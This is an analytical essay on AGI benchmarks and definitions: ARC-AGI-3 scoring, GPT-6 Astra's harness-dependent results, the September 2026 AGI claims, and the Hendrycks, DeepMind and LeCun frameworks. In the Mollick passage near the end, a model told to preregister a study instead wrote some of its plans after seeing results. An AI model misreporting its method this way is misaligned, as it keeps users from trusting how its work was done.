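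OpenAI used the same gameplay logs to estimate that the average tester would score 48 per cent. This is consistent with the 100 per cent figure because OpenAI applied the scoring rule that ARC Prize uses for machines. Under that rule, a person who gives up halfway through a game gets nothing for the later levels, which carry the most weight. A person who finishes still loses points on every level where they were slower than the median finisher, as about half of finishers are by definition. On hard levels, the baseline also comes from an unusually able group, because it excludes players who got stuck. To score 100 per cent, a person would have to finish every game at roughly the pace of the median finisher, which hardly anyone does.

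A forum comment by momom2 called the contrast between 100 per cent for humans and under 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to produce a striking result. The criticism is fair, since the headline compares what a panel of people could do with the score of a single system under a strict formula. But the gap at launch was very large by any of these standards. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time, scored 0.50 per cent, about a hundredth of OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

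That gap could reflect either poor learning or trouble reading the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested this by rebuilding the logic of five public games in short strings of text, and the human advantage in number of steps disappeared. The result is only suggestive, because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature and the text copies weren't exact. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that trouble reading the grids doesn't explain the gap, because a model given better software had solved one of the games from the original grids.

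### Astra's results

The best official score on the semi-private games rose quickly in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, and in July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. Astra followed on 3 September, scoring 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness at a cost of $26,098. With the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses memory features OpenAI built for its models, it scored 99.9 per cent at a cost of $18,817.

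Averaged over 55 games, the lower score cost about $475 per game and the higher score about $342. Human participants cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. ARC Prize said that most of this money pays for a person's time, and that electricity equivalent to the brain's energy use would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average, when run in the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning effort. That run scored 98.6 per cent; the 99.9 per cent score came from a lower effort setting. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* treats it as suspicious that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6 per cent and the published one 99.9. The different effort settings probably explain the change, since ARC Prize's own results contain both numbers and OpenAI reports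 the best score at any effort.

ARC Prize, which made the test, found that once a leading model has worked out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as a human. This was a surprise, because ARC Prize had expected that AI systems might learn to finish the games but would need far more exploration than people. Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented an algebraic shorthand for each game, in which a plan might be a short line stating which part to extend, which to retract and by how much.

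### What each harness keeps

Models such as Astra write out private reasoning before they reply. The two harnesses treat this reasoning differently.

The Standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every action. The model sees a record of earlier moves and any notes it wrote in its visible replies, and it has to reconstruct the rest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published in July 2026, adds that the official harness deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. This happened often in long games because the grids are so large.

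The Provider Adapter passes Astra's private reasoning from one action to the next. When the conversation becomes too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction. Across the runs that succeeded in both harnesses, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than the other harness and took a little over a quarter of the time, because Astra didn't have to work out the game again at every step.

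OpenAI had found the same effect in July, after wondering why a model that solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple puzzle games. With both settings switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* presents the 38.3 per cent as a win over Claude Opus 5's 30.2. But Opus 5 was scored on the harder, semi-private games in the official harness, so the two scores don't show which model was better.

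Many of the later claims have the same problem. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5, which has an official score of 30.2 per cent, completed every level once it could keep files and write code. This is a vendor's claim about its own software, and the post mentions 25 games, the size of the public set. Strands Agents also mentions that Nvidia reported 100 per cent for Opus 5 in another harness, without saying which games were used. Outside researchers can usually test only on the public games. *Schema* and *VISTA*, which appeared in September and October 2026, both test harnesses on those games alone, and *Schema* notes that the other sets are not available for general academic use.

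| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Strands Agents | Apparently public | 99.95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

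OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 per cent for Opus 5, with a footnote about Astra's harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7 per cent. That is still eight times the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Does memory belong to the system?

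The people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. Without that ability, nobody would consider how quickly they learned a game a fair measure of their intelligence. OpenAI makes a similar argument for its models, which it trains and sells to work with their earlier reasoning available. It says the settings were not designed for ARC-AGI-3, and any developer who uses its models can switch them on.

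Astra's scores at different effort settings support this view. With the Provider Adapter, they varied little, from 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to "none" to 99.9 per cent. With the Standard harness, they ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. Astra scored higher there with effort at "none" (35.2 per cent) than at "low" (17.5 per cent), possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its reasoning in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. If that is right, the Standard harness was largely measuring how well Astra performed when its private reasoning was discarded.

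ARC Prize had reason to use a bare harness, however, because engineers can build their own intelligence into a more elaborate one. At launch it refused to count any harness results on its official leaderboard, and cited a harness from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0 on another. The paper concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to games their builders haven't seen. The example doesn't clearly support this, because the game with the large gain isn't among the three the paper says the builders had worked with. Still, a harness that helps on some games and not at all on others hardly gives a model general ability.

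ARC Prize also maintains that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future AGI should manage with it. Deciding what is worth writing down is arguably part of intelligence. A shared interface is also the only way to compare models from different companies, since each company's memory features work differently. Live Science calls the adapter inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web describes it as documented features that anyone can use. Both descriptions are defensible, because anyone can use these features with OpenAI's models, but a rival company can't run its own model through them.

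Chollet drew a reasonable distinction in July. He objected to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. This also fits his 2019 definition, which would count a strategy for grid games among a system's priors, whereas the ability to remember one's own reasoning contains no information about any particular game. The Provider Adapter is acceptable by this standard. The Strands harness is harder to classify because its file and code tools are general, but the program that feeds it the games borrows from PRO-LONG, a harness that ARC Prize's testing partners had used on ARC-AGI-3.

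ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG. Astra wrote a maze solver, then a program for the patrols and another that checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its tools together, because the human participants had no code interpreter or notepad.

ARC Prize has said since September that it will publish both kinds of score. The 62.7 per cent score is better for comparing Astra with other models. The 99.9 per cent score is more relevant to whether an existing AI system can learn these games as efficiently as people can, because people play with their memories intact. The dispute matters less if the standard is an average person, because Astra appears to have beaten the typical participant in both harnesses, though it beat the official baseline only in the Provider Adapter. OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the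 easier public games, and the average on the semi-private ones is probably lower.

### Practice before the test

Action counts don't include anything the player learned before the game. In Chollet's formula, ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of $E$, the system's experience, because it leaves out training. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games could need very few actions in a new one.

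Developers could have arranged such practice, because ARC Prize released preview games in July 2025 and the full public set in March 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes indirect evidence that Opus 5 may have had it. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on the earlier Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common rules before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't identify what Anthropic used.

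There is no comparable experiment for Astra. Its near-perfect score on hidden games with mostly different rules makes simple memorization very unlikely, but practice on many kinds of grid game could still have helped. Its results on other tests were mixed. On AutomationBench, which tests office workflows, OpenAI reported a rise from 18.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.4 for Astra. But the testing company Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 on the version of its broad Intelligence Index in use at launch, and found that Astra did worse than Sol on some tasks, including customer support for banks and reasoning over long documents. If Astra had become much better at learning anything new, its improvement would be expected to be more even.

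### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's Greg Brockman was the first to connect Astra with AGI. At the launch briefing, he suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. He left users to decide whether Astra counted as AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He also announced on X that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results without using the term AGI.

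Three days later Nvidia's Jensen Huang made the claim without hedging. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. These interests don't make him wrong, but he had said much the same in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI,'*. According to TechSpot, he had then cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. The best models were scoring below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at the time, so his standard for AGI can't have been this test.

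ARC Prize accepted that Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" by the benchmark's measure of action efficiency. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model it had ever tested, in a statement that OpenAI used in its announcement. But the foundation wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop said that the evidence was lacking. The foundation's reason was that the test is narrow. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation, which isn't true of much of life outside a game.

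When ARC Prize published the human data in the spring, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." By September the dataset no longer supported that claim, and the foundation was relying on abilities the dataset didn't cover. Although this may look like moving the goalposts, ARC Prize had warned at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. Its definition requires a system to acquire *any* skill a human can, and the games test only a sample of those skills. Failing the benchmark was therefore good evidence that a system was not an AGI, but passing it doesn't settle whether a system is one. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves.

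Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, also thought the benchmark too narrow, since it covers little beyond fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he predicted that people would find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued, more fundamentally, that AGI has no definition stable enough for anyone to judge the claim, and that a high benchmark score establishes only good performance on that benchmark. Her second point seems too strict for ARC-AGI-3, where the hidden games were at least meant to test transfer to new rules, but her first applies to both Brockman and Huang.

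Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed to the criteria in a bet he had made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The bet, at 10:1 odds, was on whether AI would manage ten very different tasks, and Brundage took the optimistic side. Both regarded success at eight of the ten as strong evidence that a system was general. In remarks quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

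A bet with written conditions is better than an undefined claim, and ten varied tasks are harder to prepare for than one kind of game. But the consultancy Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. If most people couldn't do them, a system could fail Marcus's test while matching ordinary humans on everything they can do. Forrester also points out that Marcus had helped develop a different definition of AGI but didn't use it here.

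The AGI Society assessed Astra against many tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, including Turing's imitation game, the Marcus–Brundage tasks and a test that requires a robot to make coffee. Nobody had tried Astra on several of them, and for the imitation game the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalize and check it. Anyone who cites the proof to support Brockman's and Huang's claims about Astra is therefore citing mostly another model's work.

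## Two graded scales: the well-educated adult and DeepMind's levels

ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of what people can do, so ARC Prize would not call Astra an AGI even after a near-perfect score. Two other groups of researchers have tried to cover human mental ability as a whole, and to grade a system's progress instead of only passing or failing it.

### A human test battery for machines

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Gary Marcus co-authored the paper, but he answered Huang with the terms of his bet instead of this definition.

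To turn the phrase into a test, they borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, named after three psychologists. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it, explicitly or implicitly. The model comes from more than a century of studies in which psychologists gave many short tests to large groups of people and calculated which scores rose and fell together. People with a large vocabulary, for instance, usually do well on general knowledge, and vocabulary is less closely linked to the ability to rotate shapes mentally. A statistical method called factor analysis groups the related tests, and psychologists interpret each cluster as an ability. The resulting hierarchy places narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a detail, under a few broad ones, such as visual processing.

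Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten areas from the model and gave each of them 10 points out of 100. A system with all 100 points is an AGI.

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the constant that makes an integral equal 1 | 4 | 10 |
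| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the ending of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
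| Speed | Draw circles with the mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each area splits into narrower abilities worth a few points each. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples but do not provide a fixed set of questions, partly because developers sometimes train on material very close to a known test. Anyone can test a system on the tasks by hand, but two graders may reach different totals.

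GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new memories. It also got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (invented facts) and scored zero on seven of the ten speed tests, many of which involve images or sound. These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed no newer ones in August 2026.

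Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every tested area, not just anyone with a degree. A typical graduate would fall short, since the sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of a particular pose in Greek sculpture. But the scale does not combine the specialist knowledge of all educated people, and it leaves out physical skills.

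### What the total hides

Suppose two AI assistants, A and B, start work in the same office. A scores 9 in all ten areas. B scores 10 in nine areas and 0 in long-term memory storage. Both total 90.

On Monday, a manager explains to A and B how the firm wants its balance sheets laid out. On Tuesday, A remembers most of this. B is slightly better than A at arithmetic and writing, but needs the whole explanation again on Tuesday and Wednesday. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case and compare B's condition to amnesia.

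Adding up the areas treats a surplus in one as compensation for a shortage in another. Other ways of combining the scores do not. If each area is scored as a fraction from 0 to 1, the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) gives

$$A:\ \left(0.9^{10}\right)^{1/10} = 0.9 \qquad\qquad B:\ \left(1^{9} \times 0\right)^{1/10} = 0$$

GPT-5 would also score zero on this measure. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. That comparison fits a geometric mean, or simply the lowest score, better than it fits their own sum. They address this by publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 32 per cent instead of 57.

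None of this matters at a score of 100, because a system can reach it only with full marks in every area. The total is therefore a strict test of whether AGI has arrived, but a poor measure of how far away it is. If the threshold were lowered to 90, B would count as AGI.

Developers can also make a missing ability hard to see. B's manager might paste Monday's conversation into every new request, so that B appears to remember it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails once a job has built up days or weeks of material, and they make a similar argument about using web search to compensate for unreliable recall. By this reasoning, the summaries Astra relied on during long games in the Provider Adapter might count as a workaround rather than long-term memory, although ARC-AGI-3 cannot distinguish the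 two.

### From people to machines

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model is based on correlations between abilities across people, and a short test of a person relies on those correlations. If an examiner reads someone a story and asks about it half an hour later, the answers also give some indication of how well that person remembers meetings and directions, because these abilities usually go together in people. An AI system may not have the same correlations, since its developers can improve one ability without improving the others that usually accompany it in people.

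In the published scores, GPT-4 received full marks for writing a clear paragraph but none for identifying the missing letter in a word, because it takes in text in chunks that are often longer than a letter. An adult who writes well can almost always do both. GPT-5 is excellent at calculus but has no lasting memory, a combination that is similarly rare in people and usually follows a brain injury.

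Hendrycks and colleagues defend the human model by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also test narrow abilities separately, so that a system can't use its strength in one to pass a broad task meant to measure another. This partly answers the objection, since a grader who tests writing and spelling separately doesn't need to assume that a system good at one is good at the other. But even a narrow ability covers many tasks, and the tests use only a handful of examples to represent them all.

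They also cite studies by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many abilities of AI systems rise with the computing power used to train them. AI abilities therefore correlate to some extent, but this doesn't show that they fall into the same ten groups as people's. To find out, researchers would have to give the battery to many different systems and repeat the factor analysis. Only two models have published scores, which is far too few.

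The objection applies less to low scores than to high ones. A system that cannot recall a story from the day before has a real deficiency regardless of the correlations, but one that passes every sample task may still lack an ability that any person with the same marks would have.

### DeepMind's levels

Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the other scale, *Levels of AGI*, in 2023. They grade how well a system performs and, separately, whether it is narrow or general. "General" means that it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The five grades of performance are:

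- emerging: about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better;
- competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult;
- expert: at least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults;
- virtuoso: at least at the 99th percentile;
- superhuman: better than everyone.

Deep Blue was a "virtuoso" narrow AI on this scale. The chatbots of 2023 were "emerging AGI", and no system had reached "competent AGI", which requires matching the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones notes that the scheme treats autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person in charge, separately.

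A skilled adult is someone who already has the relevant skill, so examiners would compare a system's English prose with that of people fluent and literate in English. This comparison is more demanding than ARC Prize's, which uses members of the public. It also works badly for unfamiliar tasks, such as a new game, because nobody is skilled at them yet. The levels therefore cover unfamiliar tasks mainly through the requirement to learn new skills, and Morris and colleagues gave that requirement no particular weight. Because the levels require performance on only "most" tasks, a system could also meet them with a gap like B's.

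Morris and colleagues described what a suitable set of benchmarks would need, but did not build one. Aguilera Briones adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further, and that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, cited by Lassiter and Bent, object to sorting systems into just two classes, narrow and general. An AI that did all of an accountant's work and nothing else would fit neither class well.

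Google DeepMind used the scale to limit the scope of its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The safeguards it proposes are for systems up to the fourth level, which the paper calls "exceptional" instead of "virtuoso". AI at this level matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A rough definition is good enough for setting the scope of a plan, because nobody gains or loses a legal right if a system is slightly above or below the line.

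### A profile in place of a level

In March 2026, DeepMind researchers including Morris and Legg returned to measurement in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). They argue that existing tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They do not count speed, which makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score, as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware, but they still want testers to measure it.

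The human baseline would come from testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, a group closer to the general population than the skilled adults of the 2023 levels. People and machines would get the same instructions and tools, and an independent party would audit the tasks and results. For each of the ten faculties, the examiners would calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms, then plot the percentages as a profile.

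Burnell and colleagues hold that a system behind people in any faculty does not match their generality, so strength in other faculties cannot make up for the weakness. Strengths can still offset weaknesses within a faculty, because the examiners have to combine many tasks into each of the ten scores. A system might score above the median for learning because it is excellent at learning facts, even though it is hopeless at learning by watching someone.

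Few people would score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in 1,024 would. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be one in eleven. Burnell and colleagues write that a system with such scores would match at least half of the people in the sample, which is true in each faculty separately but not across all ten at once.

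They are more open than Hendrycks and colleagues about the difficulty of applying an account of human cognition to machines. They think it likely that some features of human cognition are irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems have, or will develop, processes that people lack. They therefore present the ten faculties as a starting point, and say researchers still need to show how each relates to performance in real work.

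Hendrycks and colleagues see tools that substitute for memory as workarounds. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system with its built-in tools, since customers use them together and outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest of the system. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures searching instead of memory. Giving the human participants the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

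So far, Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only of hypothetical systems. They say that metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lack good tests, and that many of the good tests for other faculties are public and therefore open to contamination.

### How much unfamiliar tasks count

The area of the Hendrycks battery closest to the definition by unfamiliar tasks is on-the-spot reasoning, which covers problems that a person cannot solve by habit alone. It is worth 10 of the 100 points, and abstract puzzles like those in ARC belong there. One of its tests is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which one counts. The examiner says only "right" or "wrong", and changes the rule from time to time without announcing it. This test is worth 1 point, which GPT-5 did not earn, and it resembles ARC-AGI-3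 more closely than anything else in the battery.

The 10 points for memory storage also reward learning, but mostly in the sense of remembering what someone has said or shown. A system with no on-the-spot reasoning could in principle still score 90. The card test is also a weak test of how a system handles the unfamiliar, because psychologists have used and described it for decades and a language model has probably read about it. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase questions and use similar but different ones.

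Burnell and colleagues treat learning as a separate faculty and divide it into six kinds, including forming concepts, learning from reward and learning by observation. They add that robust systems should retain what they learn, while many current ones learn only during training or within a single conversation. They place fluid reasoning, the use of newly found patterns to solve new problems, under problem solving. They also want the questions for all ten faculties to be kept private, but ARC-AGI-2 showed that private questions can still be of a familiar kind.

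Both scales thus reward many skills that people normally learn through schooling and practice. Unlike Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, neither divides a score by the experience that went into it. A developer could make most of the progress on either scale by thoroughly preparing a system for known subjects. The scales do cover abilities that ARC-AGI-3 omits, such as hearing, conversation and remembering what happened the day before.

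### The uneven profile in late 2026

The word "jagged" entered this discussion through Dell'Acqua and colleagues' 2023 field experiment with management consultants. AI help improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that because of this unevenness, a model that is very good on average may still be hard to use if people can't tell where it will fail. The unevenness may arise because, as *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests, training data record what people do but reveal little about some of the brain functions behind it, so models acquire those functions poorly.

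Scores still differ by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra has a record 170 for mathematics on the research institute Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. The gap is larger in ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Fable 5.1 and Astra did best, averaging 65 per cent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a later round with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two led Epoch's index, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

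Models have also improved at some tasks outside their usual training. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 can control robots in tasks it was never explicitly trained for. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, against 29.8 for Astra and 27.6 for Fable 5.1. The claim rules out only explicit training, so the model may still have been trained on an unknown amount of related material.

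Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, gave the most detailed account of its strengths and gaps in his newsletter One Useful Thing in November 2026. He took AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and judged that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there, or "Jagged AGI".

In one test, he gave the model a fairly unfamiliar task, which was to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he knew, no public instructions existed. Fable 5.2 studied the keyboard's two control apps to learn how to light the keys and detect movements of the knob and joystick. It then wrote six playable games at the first attempt. The device was new to it, but programming is one of the skills that developers train most heavily.

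Mollick then asked the model for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take twenty minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Such a plan from a team of his MBA students would have impressed Mollick. He stopped before launch, so he didn't learn whether the model could run the business, though he doubted it could do so alone.

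The weaknesses Mollick saw were mostly in judgement. He asked for an enjoyable website based on a famously hard literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game with bells to ring. The model corrected each fault within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. In another test, it wrote an economics paper on how filing fees affect the number of new companies. Mollick thought the research design was clever and the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages, because the model responded to every criticism by adding more analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to preregister the study, which means publicly fixing the hypothesis and methods in advance. Instead, the model kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after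 seeing earlier results.

This is one person's experience with prompts he chose himself, and no human has fully checked the economics paper. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but couldn't afford to repeat it. The label is also loose. Mollick had suggested "Jagged AGI" for o3 and Gemini 2.5 in April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, and a month later o3 scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. In 2025 he stressed that the models were unreliable. By November 2026 he thought that simple errors and hallucinations no longer explained the unevenness, which made it harder to describe.

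Other users report a similar weakness in a competing model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wanted. Mollick was not always sure whether he had found a failing in Fable 5.2, a difference in taste or a flaw in his instructions. The Hendrycks battery has no area for noticing that one's own work is dull or far too long. Burnell and colleagues would probably count this skill as metacognition, one of the faculties they say still lack good tests.

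## Two arguments from the limits of human ability

Nobody is good at everything. A fine surgeon may be a poor cook, and the best chess player alive loses to a program on an ordinary computer. In February 2026 two groups of researchers started from this fact and drew opposite conclusions about AGI. One group, which included the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, concluded that human intelligence is too specialized to be called "general", and that the field should give up the term AGI. The other concluded that people are generally intelligent despite their gaps, so an AI system with gaps can be too, and argued that AGI already existed by that standard.

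### The case for giving up the term

LeCun had said on a podcast in late 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence," according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His main example was chess, which people play badly because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible sequences of moves.

He developed the argument with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They distinguish two reasons for calling human intelligence general: an average educated adult can do many different things, and people can specialize in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They reject both as circular, because each measures generality by the range of things people do, a standard people are bound to meet. Magnus Carlsen is superb at chess by human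 standards, but programmers can easily write software that plays far better. Evolution made people good at what their survival required, and they rarely notice what they can't do.

Goldfeder and colleagues then set three conditions for a useful definition of AGI. It must be feasible, so that someone could in theory build a system that meets it. It must be consistent, so that any system that meets it really is general. It must also be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They find that none of the definitions they consider meets all three conditions.

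| Definition | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: match a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human cognition isn't general |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind: do nearly any cognitive task that humans can | Not consistent | Covers only human tasks, and only cognitive ones |
| Chollet: skill-acquisition efficiency | Not consistent | Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" |
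| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Not feasible | Finite resources can't produce such performance |
| Legg and Hutter: achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | The range includes every computable environment |
| OpenAI: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not consistent, and not assessable | Covers only paid work, and the list of tasks keeps growing |

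OpenAI's wording has two verdicts because it appears twice in the original table, once under the name of Morris and colleagues.

The "not consistent" verdicts are objections to the word "general" and would disappear if everyone said "human-level AI" instead. Goldfeder and colleagues expected this reply. They answer that the name of a field's goal matters because researchers who think humans are general will aim too low and merely imitate them. That may be a good reason to choose a different goal, but researchers can still test whether a system matches a well-educated adult. "General" can also describe something with limits. A general practitioner, for example, doesn't perform heart surgery. Chollet used the word this way when he accepted that human intelligence is specialized and limited his measure to tasks that matter to people.

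### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The "not feasible" verdicts are stronger claims. Goldfeder and colleagues base them partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem weighted equally.

A learner sees that the first two light bulbs in a row of three are on and has to predict whether the third is on or off. Only two arrangements fit what it has seen, one with the third bulb on and one with it off. If all arrangements are equally likely, no method of prediction will be right more than half the time. A longer row doesn't help, because after 999 bulbs that are all on, the next is still equally likely to be on or off.

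The result depends entirely on the equal weights. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that equal weights imply that the examples a learner has seen give it no evidence about the ones it hasn't, so seeing the sun rise every day would be no reason to expect it to rise tomorrow. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption "misguided" and says that it seems absurd in any real situation. Some learners do better than others when the weights favour simple patterns, as they do in Legg and Hutter's formula. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and argues that neural networks are well suited to it.

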